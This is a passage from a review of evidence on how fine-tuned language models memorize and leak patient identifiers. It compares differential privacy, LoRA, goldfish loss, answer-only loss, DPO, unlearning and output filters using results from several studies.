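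All these measures remove some details and leave others, and the details that remain can become easier to extract. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* by inserting real email addresses into Wikipedia text, each once, and fine-tuning GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on that text. They saved the model after every tenth of training and gave each version 25,000 short prompts taken from web pages.

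Some addresses could not be extracted soon after the model had trained on them but became extractable later, usually because the model had since trained on text with similar names. In some settings, these made up as much as a third of the memorized addresses. When the researchers removed text containing the same names and repeated that part of training, 167 of 177 such addresses were no longer extractable. Adding the addresses of more people to the training data could also increase the extraction of other people's addresses by as much as 7.5 times.

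This suggests that removing most identifiers should usually help protect the ones a program misses. But Borkar and colleagues also found that removing some people's addresses and retraining could make other people's addresses extractable when they had not been before.

One possible reason is that similar identifiers compete. Suppose that after "ruth." a model gives "miller" a probability of 0.5 and "millichap" 0.3, and always prints the most likely continuation. If Ruth Miller asks the hospital to remove her data and the hospital trains a new model without it, "millichap" may become the most likely continuation. Ruth Millichap's address then appears for the first time, although her own data hasn't changed.

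Email addresses share first names and domains, so they may compete more than phone numbers or diagnoses do. Still, an audit done before a deletion does not show that the remaining patients are safe afterwards. A hospital that removes someone's notes and retrains its model should repeat the audit for everyone whose notes remain in the training data.

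## Trials of changes to training

De-identification protects only the details that a person or program recognizes as identifying. A hospital can also change how it trains the model, so that the model stores less of whatever the notes contain. Differentially private training (DP-SGD) does this by clipping gradients and adding noise. Other methods train fewer parameters, skip some tokens or teach a finished model to withhold names.

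### Differential privacy during fine-tuning

*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to fine-tune Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Full fine-tuning changes all of these parameters, and head fine-tuning changes only the last layer. LoRA trains about a million added parameters. Prefix tuning leaves the model unchanged and trains numbers that act as an artificial opening to every text.

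Some of the private data resembled Pythia's pretraining data (books, computer code and Enron emails), and some did not (chat dialogues with summaries, and German Wikipedia articles). The table shows the average AUC of a strong membership inference attack.

| Method | Dissimilar text, no DP | Dissimilar, ε = 8 | Dissimilar, ε = 0.1 | Similar text, no DP | Similar, ε = 8 | Similar, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
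| Full fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Head fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Prefix tuning | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| LoRA | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

Without differential privacy, the attack was nearly perfect, and an epsilon of 8 weakened it but left a clear signal. This attacker had a second model that few outsiders could obtain, trained in the same way on another part of the same dataset. When the attacker had only the original Pythia-1B for comparison, the average AUC at an epsilon of 8 was 0.51 for dissimilar text and 0.55 for similar text.

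Marek and colleagues conclude that private data leak more when they resemble the pretraining data. Books that were in the pretraining data leaked about as much as similar books that were not (0.76 and 0.77 at an epsilon of 8), so resemblance seems to matter more than actual overlap. But the effect is small and inconsistent. It reversed for head fine-tuning and in another model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, where dissimilar text had the higher average (0.84 compared with 0.81). A hospital's notes therefore aren't necessarily safer because they look unlike web pages.

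At an epsilon of 0.1, the attack's average AUCs were 0.61 and 0.64, which are higher than the guarantee for single passages should allow. The attack uses two models with this guarantee. If the researchers had assigned each passage independently to one of them, and delta were negligible, the AUC could not exceed about 0.55. One possible reason for the higher results is that the guarantee covers chunks of 256 tokens, and several chunks of one document may have gone to the same model. A hospital that protected individual notes instead of patients would have the same problem.

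### Rare, common and invisible canaries

Marek and colleagues also planted canaries by adding ten tokens to the start of 1% of the texts. The tokens were random, among the rarest in the data, among the most common, or invisible characters such as zero-width spaces. The team ranked each planted opening against 256 alternatives of the same type, so the highest possible exposure was about 8. Openings that the model has not memorized have a median exposure of about 1, but a few high scores raise the average to 1.44. These are the results for dissimilar text.

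| Type of opening | Full fine-tuning, no DP | LoRA, no DP | Average of all four methods, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.33 | 2.59 | 1.64 |
| Rare | 4.21 | 2.01 | 1.65 |
| Common | 5.49 | 2.37 | 1.89 |
| Invisible | 6.81 | 3.18 | 1.72 |

Even a fairly weak privacy guarantee, epsilon 8, reduced exposure almost to chance for all four types. Without that guarantee, openings made of rare tokens were the least memorized, whereas Panda and colleagues had found rare tokens easier to detect than random ones. Token rarity alone is therefore a poor guide to which records need protection.

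With full fine-tuning on similar text, the exposure of random openings was 1.56 at an epsilon of 8 but 3.74 at an epsilon of 0.1, where it should have been lower. Marek and colleagues describe exposure at 0.1 as close to guessing and don't explain this exception. They chose training settings separately for each epsilon, which may have contributed to the higher figure.

### The cost in accuracy

This protection came partly from the models learning less. On the dialogues, the average score for word overlap with the correct text fell from 40.7 without differential privacy to 34.8 at an epsilon of 8 and 16.7 at 0.1. The average loss at 0.1 was 2.76, slightly worse than the model's 2.75 before fine-tuning. On German Wikipedia, the models gained nothing from fine-tuning even at an epsilon of 8. Marek and colleagues recommend an epsilon below 0.1 for practical protection, but on the dialogues this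 would have removed the whole benefit of fine-tuning.

Differential privacy can lower a model's performance less when there is more training data, because the same noise matters less when many records push the model in the same direction. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a billion-parameter model on two collections of German hospital documents. With 26,306 discharge summaries, differential privacy lowered the quality score of the model's follow-up plans only from 0.719 to 0.701. With 2,553 pathology reports, differential privacy with an epsilon of 6 lowered the score for extracting information from 0.862 to 0.551. The tasks also differed, so dataset size may not be the only reason.

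Average scores can hide the loss of rare facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, for 15 passes. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an epsilon of 30, it learned a fact only if the fact appeared at least 60 times per pass. At an epsilon of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times in total. The experiment had only five facts at each frequency, and larger datasets need less noise for the same epsilon, so these thresholds would differ for a hospital's records.

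The noise kept the model from learning a fact that appears 900 times, even though the formal guarantee provides almost no protection for a fact repeated that often. This is good for privacy, but the same noise that keeps a model from learning Anna Miller's phone number could also keep it from learning how doctors treat Erdheim–Chester disease, as expected from the long-tail argument.

Models trained with differential privacy may also make up what they haven't learned, and in a medical model an invented dose could do more harm than a missing one. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles, including some about recent AI systems. They then had it write articles on those systems. An automatic checker rated 37.7% of its claims correct after fine-tuning without differential privacy, 31.6% after fine-tuning with it at an epsilon of 8, and 32.9% before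 fine-tuning. Human reviewers also found more unsupported claims with differential privacy, even at an epsilon of 16.

Applying the privacy noise selectively can limit the loss of accuracy. Zhao and colleagues, who tested their method with planted six-digit numbers, used ordinary training for text that a screening program classified as safe and private training for the rest. They reported that the resulting model predicted text almost as accurately as one trained without protection. The method still relies partly on the screening program, so a surname the program misses gets less protection than one it finds.

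### A model trained privately from the start

*VaultGemma* describes a one-billion-parameter Google model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. The guarantee has an epsilon of 2 and a delta of about 1 in 9 billion, but it covers individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, not documents or people. A long document may span several sequences, and short documents may share one. The developers also sampled some documents up to seven times and treated each copy as a separate unit.

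The rule for groups of records shows how much these copies matter. For a random nine-digit number, the guarantee gives these limits on an attacker's chance of guessing it:

| Sequences that contain the number | Highest chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 7.5 in a billion |
| 7 | about 0.12% |
| 11 or more | no limit |

Google tested VaultGemma on about a million passages from its training data, giving it 50 tokens of each and comparing the 50 it generated next with the original. It found no memorized passages, even when it counted close matches. Earlier Gemma models trained without differential privacy did memorize some passages, and VaultGemma used the training recipe of one of them, so differential privacy probably explains the difference.

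This is weaker evidence about personal details, because the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) also found no personal information in the memorized output of Gemma 3, which has no such guarantee. The test also looks for long passages, so it could miss a phone number.

VaultGemma correctly answered 11.2% of the questions in a trivia test, compared with 39.8% for a Gemma 3 model of similar size and 6.0% for the largest GPT-2 model, from 2019. Ramesh and colleagues had the same models write about scientific topics. VaultGemma's claims were correct 39.5% of the time, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3's. VaultGemma's claims were correct about as often as those of GPT-2, which was released before the Wikipedia articles on these topics existed.

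A hospital could start from VaultGemma, but the model's guarantee would not cover notes used later for fine-tuning. To protect those notes, the hospital would need private fine-tuning with each patient as the protected unit. A literature search found no clinical language model trained this way and then tested for extraction. Marek and colleagues protected chunks of 256 tokens, and Ramesh and colleagues protected sequences of 512. Szep and colleagues had real hospital documents but could not group them by patient. We know in theory how to protect all forty of Anna Miller's notes together, but not how much accuracy the model would lose.

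### Whether LoRA protects by itself

LoRA, which trains relatively few parameters, can reduce memorization without preventing it. In the canary test by Marek and colleagues, it reduced the exposure of random openings from 6.33 to 2.59 without differential privacy. This came with little loss of accuracy, as the word-overlap score on the dialogues was 44.0 for LoRA and 44.3 for full fine-tuning. But the strong attack still identified training texts with an average AUC of 0.93 for dissimilar text and 1.00 for similar text.

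The canary results also come from strings that do not resemble patient notes. Mitchell and colleagues found that the smallest LoRA matrices memorized realistic emails more easily than strange ones. LoRA should not be treated as protection, because the models that Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned with it revealed many phone numbers from emails that appeared once and most of those from emails that appeared five times.

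Making the LoRA matrices smaller may not help much either. When Szep and colleagues made them eight times larger, the model printed about the same number of names from the notes, repeats included, though more distinct names. LoRA therefore seems a reasonable choice for a hospital that also uses differential privacy, but a poor substitute for it.

### Skipping tokens during training

Goldfish loss is a training method designed to prevent word-for-word copying. It leaves certain tokens out of the error calculation, so the model never learns to predict them in that passage, though it can still use them to predict later tokens. To reproduce the passage, the model has to guess each skipped token, and one wrong guess may change the rest of the text.

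The program has to skip the same tokens every time a passage appears, or the model would learn the tokens skipped in one copy from another. It chooses them with a hash, a fixed calculation based on the preceding tokens. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) reports that this can resist memorization even after the model trains on 100 copies of a passage, though the method offers no guarantee.

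*Apertus* (2025) describes a larger test on open Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The developers inserted passages from old books into the training data up to 128 times. They then gave the models between 50 and 5,000 tokens of each passage and compared the next 500 tokens the models generated with the original. The overlap score was about 0.18, where 1 is a complete match, and it was no higher for passages inserted 128 times than for passages that were never inserted.

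*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compares goldfish loss with ordinary training. After training on 128 copies of each passage, a standard model with 8 billion parameters scored above 0.95 on most passages, while models trained with goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. Goldfish loss skipped 2% of tokens, and the models trained with it remained competitive on standard benchmarks. This is strong evidence that goldfish loss works for long passages.

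It reveals little about a ten-digit phone number. If the program skips each token with a fixed probability, we can easily calculate the chance that it skips none of the tokens in a string.

| Text | None skipped at a 2% rate | None skipped at a 25% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Book passage of 500 tokens | 1 in 24,000 | practically never |
| Phone number in ten tokens | 82% | 6% |
| Phone number in four tokens | 92% | 32% |

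At a 2% skip rate, the model would train on every digit of most phone numbers. Even if the program skipped one digit, an attacker who could extract the other nine would have only ten numbers to try. The goldfish paper suggests a higher rate for sensitive text, which would protect more numbers, but at 25% the program would also skip a quarter of the medical content.

Repeating an identifier in different contexts could remove even this protection. In the version that *Positional Fragility in LLMs* tested, the choice of skipped tokens depends on the preceding 50 tokens. If Anna Miller's number follows different text in each note, the program will skip different digits, and the model will eventually train on all of them. The *Apertus* test also excluded highly structured or repetitive passages, so its results may not apply to a list of contact details.

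### Personal details in the input and the answer

Developers often fine-tune a model on pairs of inputs and answers, such as a patient's history and a doctor's follow-up plan. They can calculate the loss on the answer alone, so that the model reads the personal details in the input but doesn't train directly on predicting them.

Szep and colleagues studied names that appeared only in the inputs. They gave each model 50 tokens from a discharge summary and the first letter of the name that followed, then counted how many names it completed correctly. They also tested two countermeasures applied after fine-tuning. UnDial, an unlearning method, lowers the scores of selected names. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer text with the names masked. The table gives averages over several training runs, except for the original model.

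| Model | Correct completions | Quality of follow-up plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original, before fine-tuning | 25 | 0.523 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.6 | 0.719 |
| Differential privacy | 27.3 | 0.701 |
| UnDial | 29.0 | 0.700 |
| DPO | 31.0 | 0.721 |

Szep and colleagues describe the best reduction, about 40%, as leaving much room for improvement. But the original model, which had never trained on these documents, also completed 25 names, presumably by guessing. Relative to that baseline, differential privacy removed nearly all of the increase caused by fine-tuning, and the other two methods removed most of it. When the first letter was not given, even the model with ordinary fine-tuning completed only about one name correctly.

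A fourth countermeasure, which penalized the prediction of names during fine-tuning, backfired. In its only reported run on the summaries, the model correctly completed 142 different names a total of 6,841 times. Trying to suppress particular details can therefore make them easier to extract, so the hospital should audit the resulting model.

The same study reports that a name's frequency explained only 24% of the variation in how often the model printed it. However, the measure counted any name that occurred anywhere in the dataset, and the model printed almost as many of these before fine-tuning (9,638) as after (11,754). The count therefore probably reflects common German names more than memorization, so the result may not contradict the *Hubble* experiments.

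In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' questions by topic and gave some invented customers a random four-digit code. The answer always included the code, but the input either included it or had it redacted. Median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 copies when the input included the code, but reached the maximum of 13.3 by 16 copies when the code was redacted.

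The model learned to copy the code when it was visible, so it did not need to memorize it. When the code was hidden, the model could answer correctly only by memorizing which code belonged to which customer. Memorization was generally in between when the researchers supplied the code in a scrambled form that the model could decode. All the fine-tuned models sorted the questions with over 91% accuracy, compared with 56% before fine-tuning.

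This experiment doesn't directly test the effect of leaving the input out of the loss, because the researchers left it out in every run. A direct test would train two models on the same notes and include the input in the loss for only one of them. The results also show a danger in partial de-identification. If a hospital removes Anna Miller's phone number from the input notes but leaves it in the letters used as answers, the model has to memorize the number. The hospital should therefore take particular care to remove identifiers from the answers.

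### Preventing storage and hiding it

Some of these methods reduce what the model stores, while others mainly change what it prints. Szep and colleagues' results for a model with 8 billion parameters suggest that DPO mainly changes what the model prints. The original model, which had never seen the documents, completed 83 names, the fine-tuned one 48 and the one with DPO only 3. DPO must therefore have taught the model to withhold names in general, including ones it could have guessed. The test covered only generated text, so we don't know whether the names were still stored. The same uncertainty applies to UnDial.

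An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks anything that looks like, for example, a phone number, but the information remains in the model. Filtering requires few resources and leaves the model's accuracy unchanged. However, the filter may miss digits written as words, and it cannot easily recognize that a diagnosis belongs to a particular patient. It also gives no protection if the hospital publishes the model's parameters, because anyone can then run the model without the filter.

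Training for fewer passes should reduce memorization and may also improve accuracy, since the model trained on family-practice notes was worse at predicting new notes after the third pass than after the first.

The size of the training steps also affects memorization. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, when the steps stayed the same size, codes with eight copies had a median exposure of 3.7 if they appeared early in training and 13.3 if they appeared late. When the steps gradually shrank, the order reversed, with medians of 8.8 for early codes and 1.3 for late ones. A hospital that uses shrinking steps might therefore reduce memorization of its most sensitive notes by training on them last, but nobody has tested this on patient records.

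The table summarizes the evidence for each method by how an identifier or fact appears in the notes.

| Method | Identifier in one note | Identifier repeated in many notes | Fact reworded in many notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy per note or passage | Mathematical limit; much less extraction in tests | Limit weakens quickly with each copy, though the noise may still help | Same weakness; no extraction test found |
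| Differential privacy per patient | Mathematical limit; no clinical trial found | Same limit if all the notes belong to one patient; no clinical trial found | Same limit if all the notes belong to one patient; no clinical trial found |
| LoRA alone | Many phone numbers still extractable | Most phone numbers extractable after five copies | No test found |
| Goldfish loss at a 2% rate | Little protection for short numbers, by calculation | Works for long, identical passages; little protection for short numbers, by calculation | No test found |
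| Error calculated on the answer only, with the identifier visible in the input | Little memorization of invented codes | Little memorization even after 64 copies | No test found |
| Fewer passes | Probably helps; no direct test on patient notes | Probably helps; no direct test on patient notes | Probably helps; no direct test on patient notes |
| DPO or unlearning | Fewer names printed, but they may still be stored | Fewer names printed, but they may still be stored | No test found |
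| Output filter | Hides formats it recognizes | Hides formats it recognizes | Likely to miss most of them |
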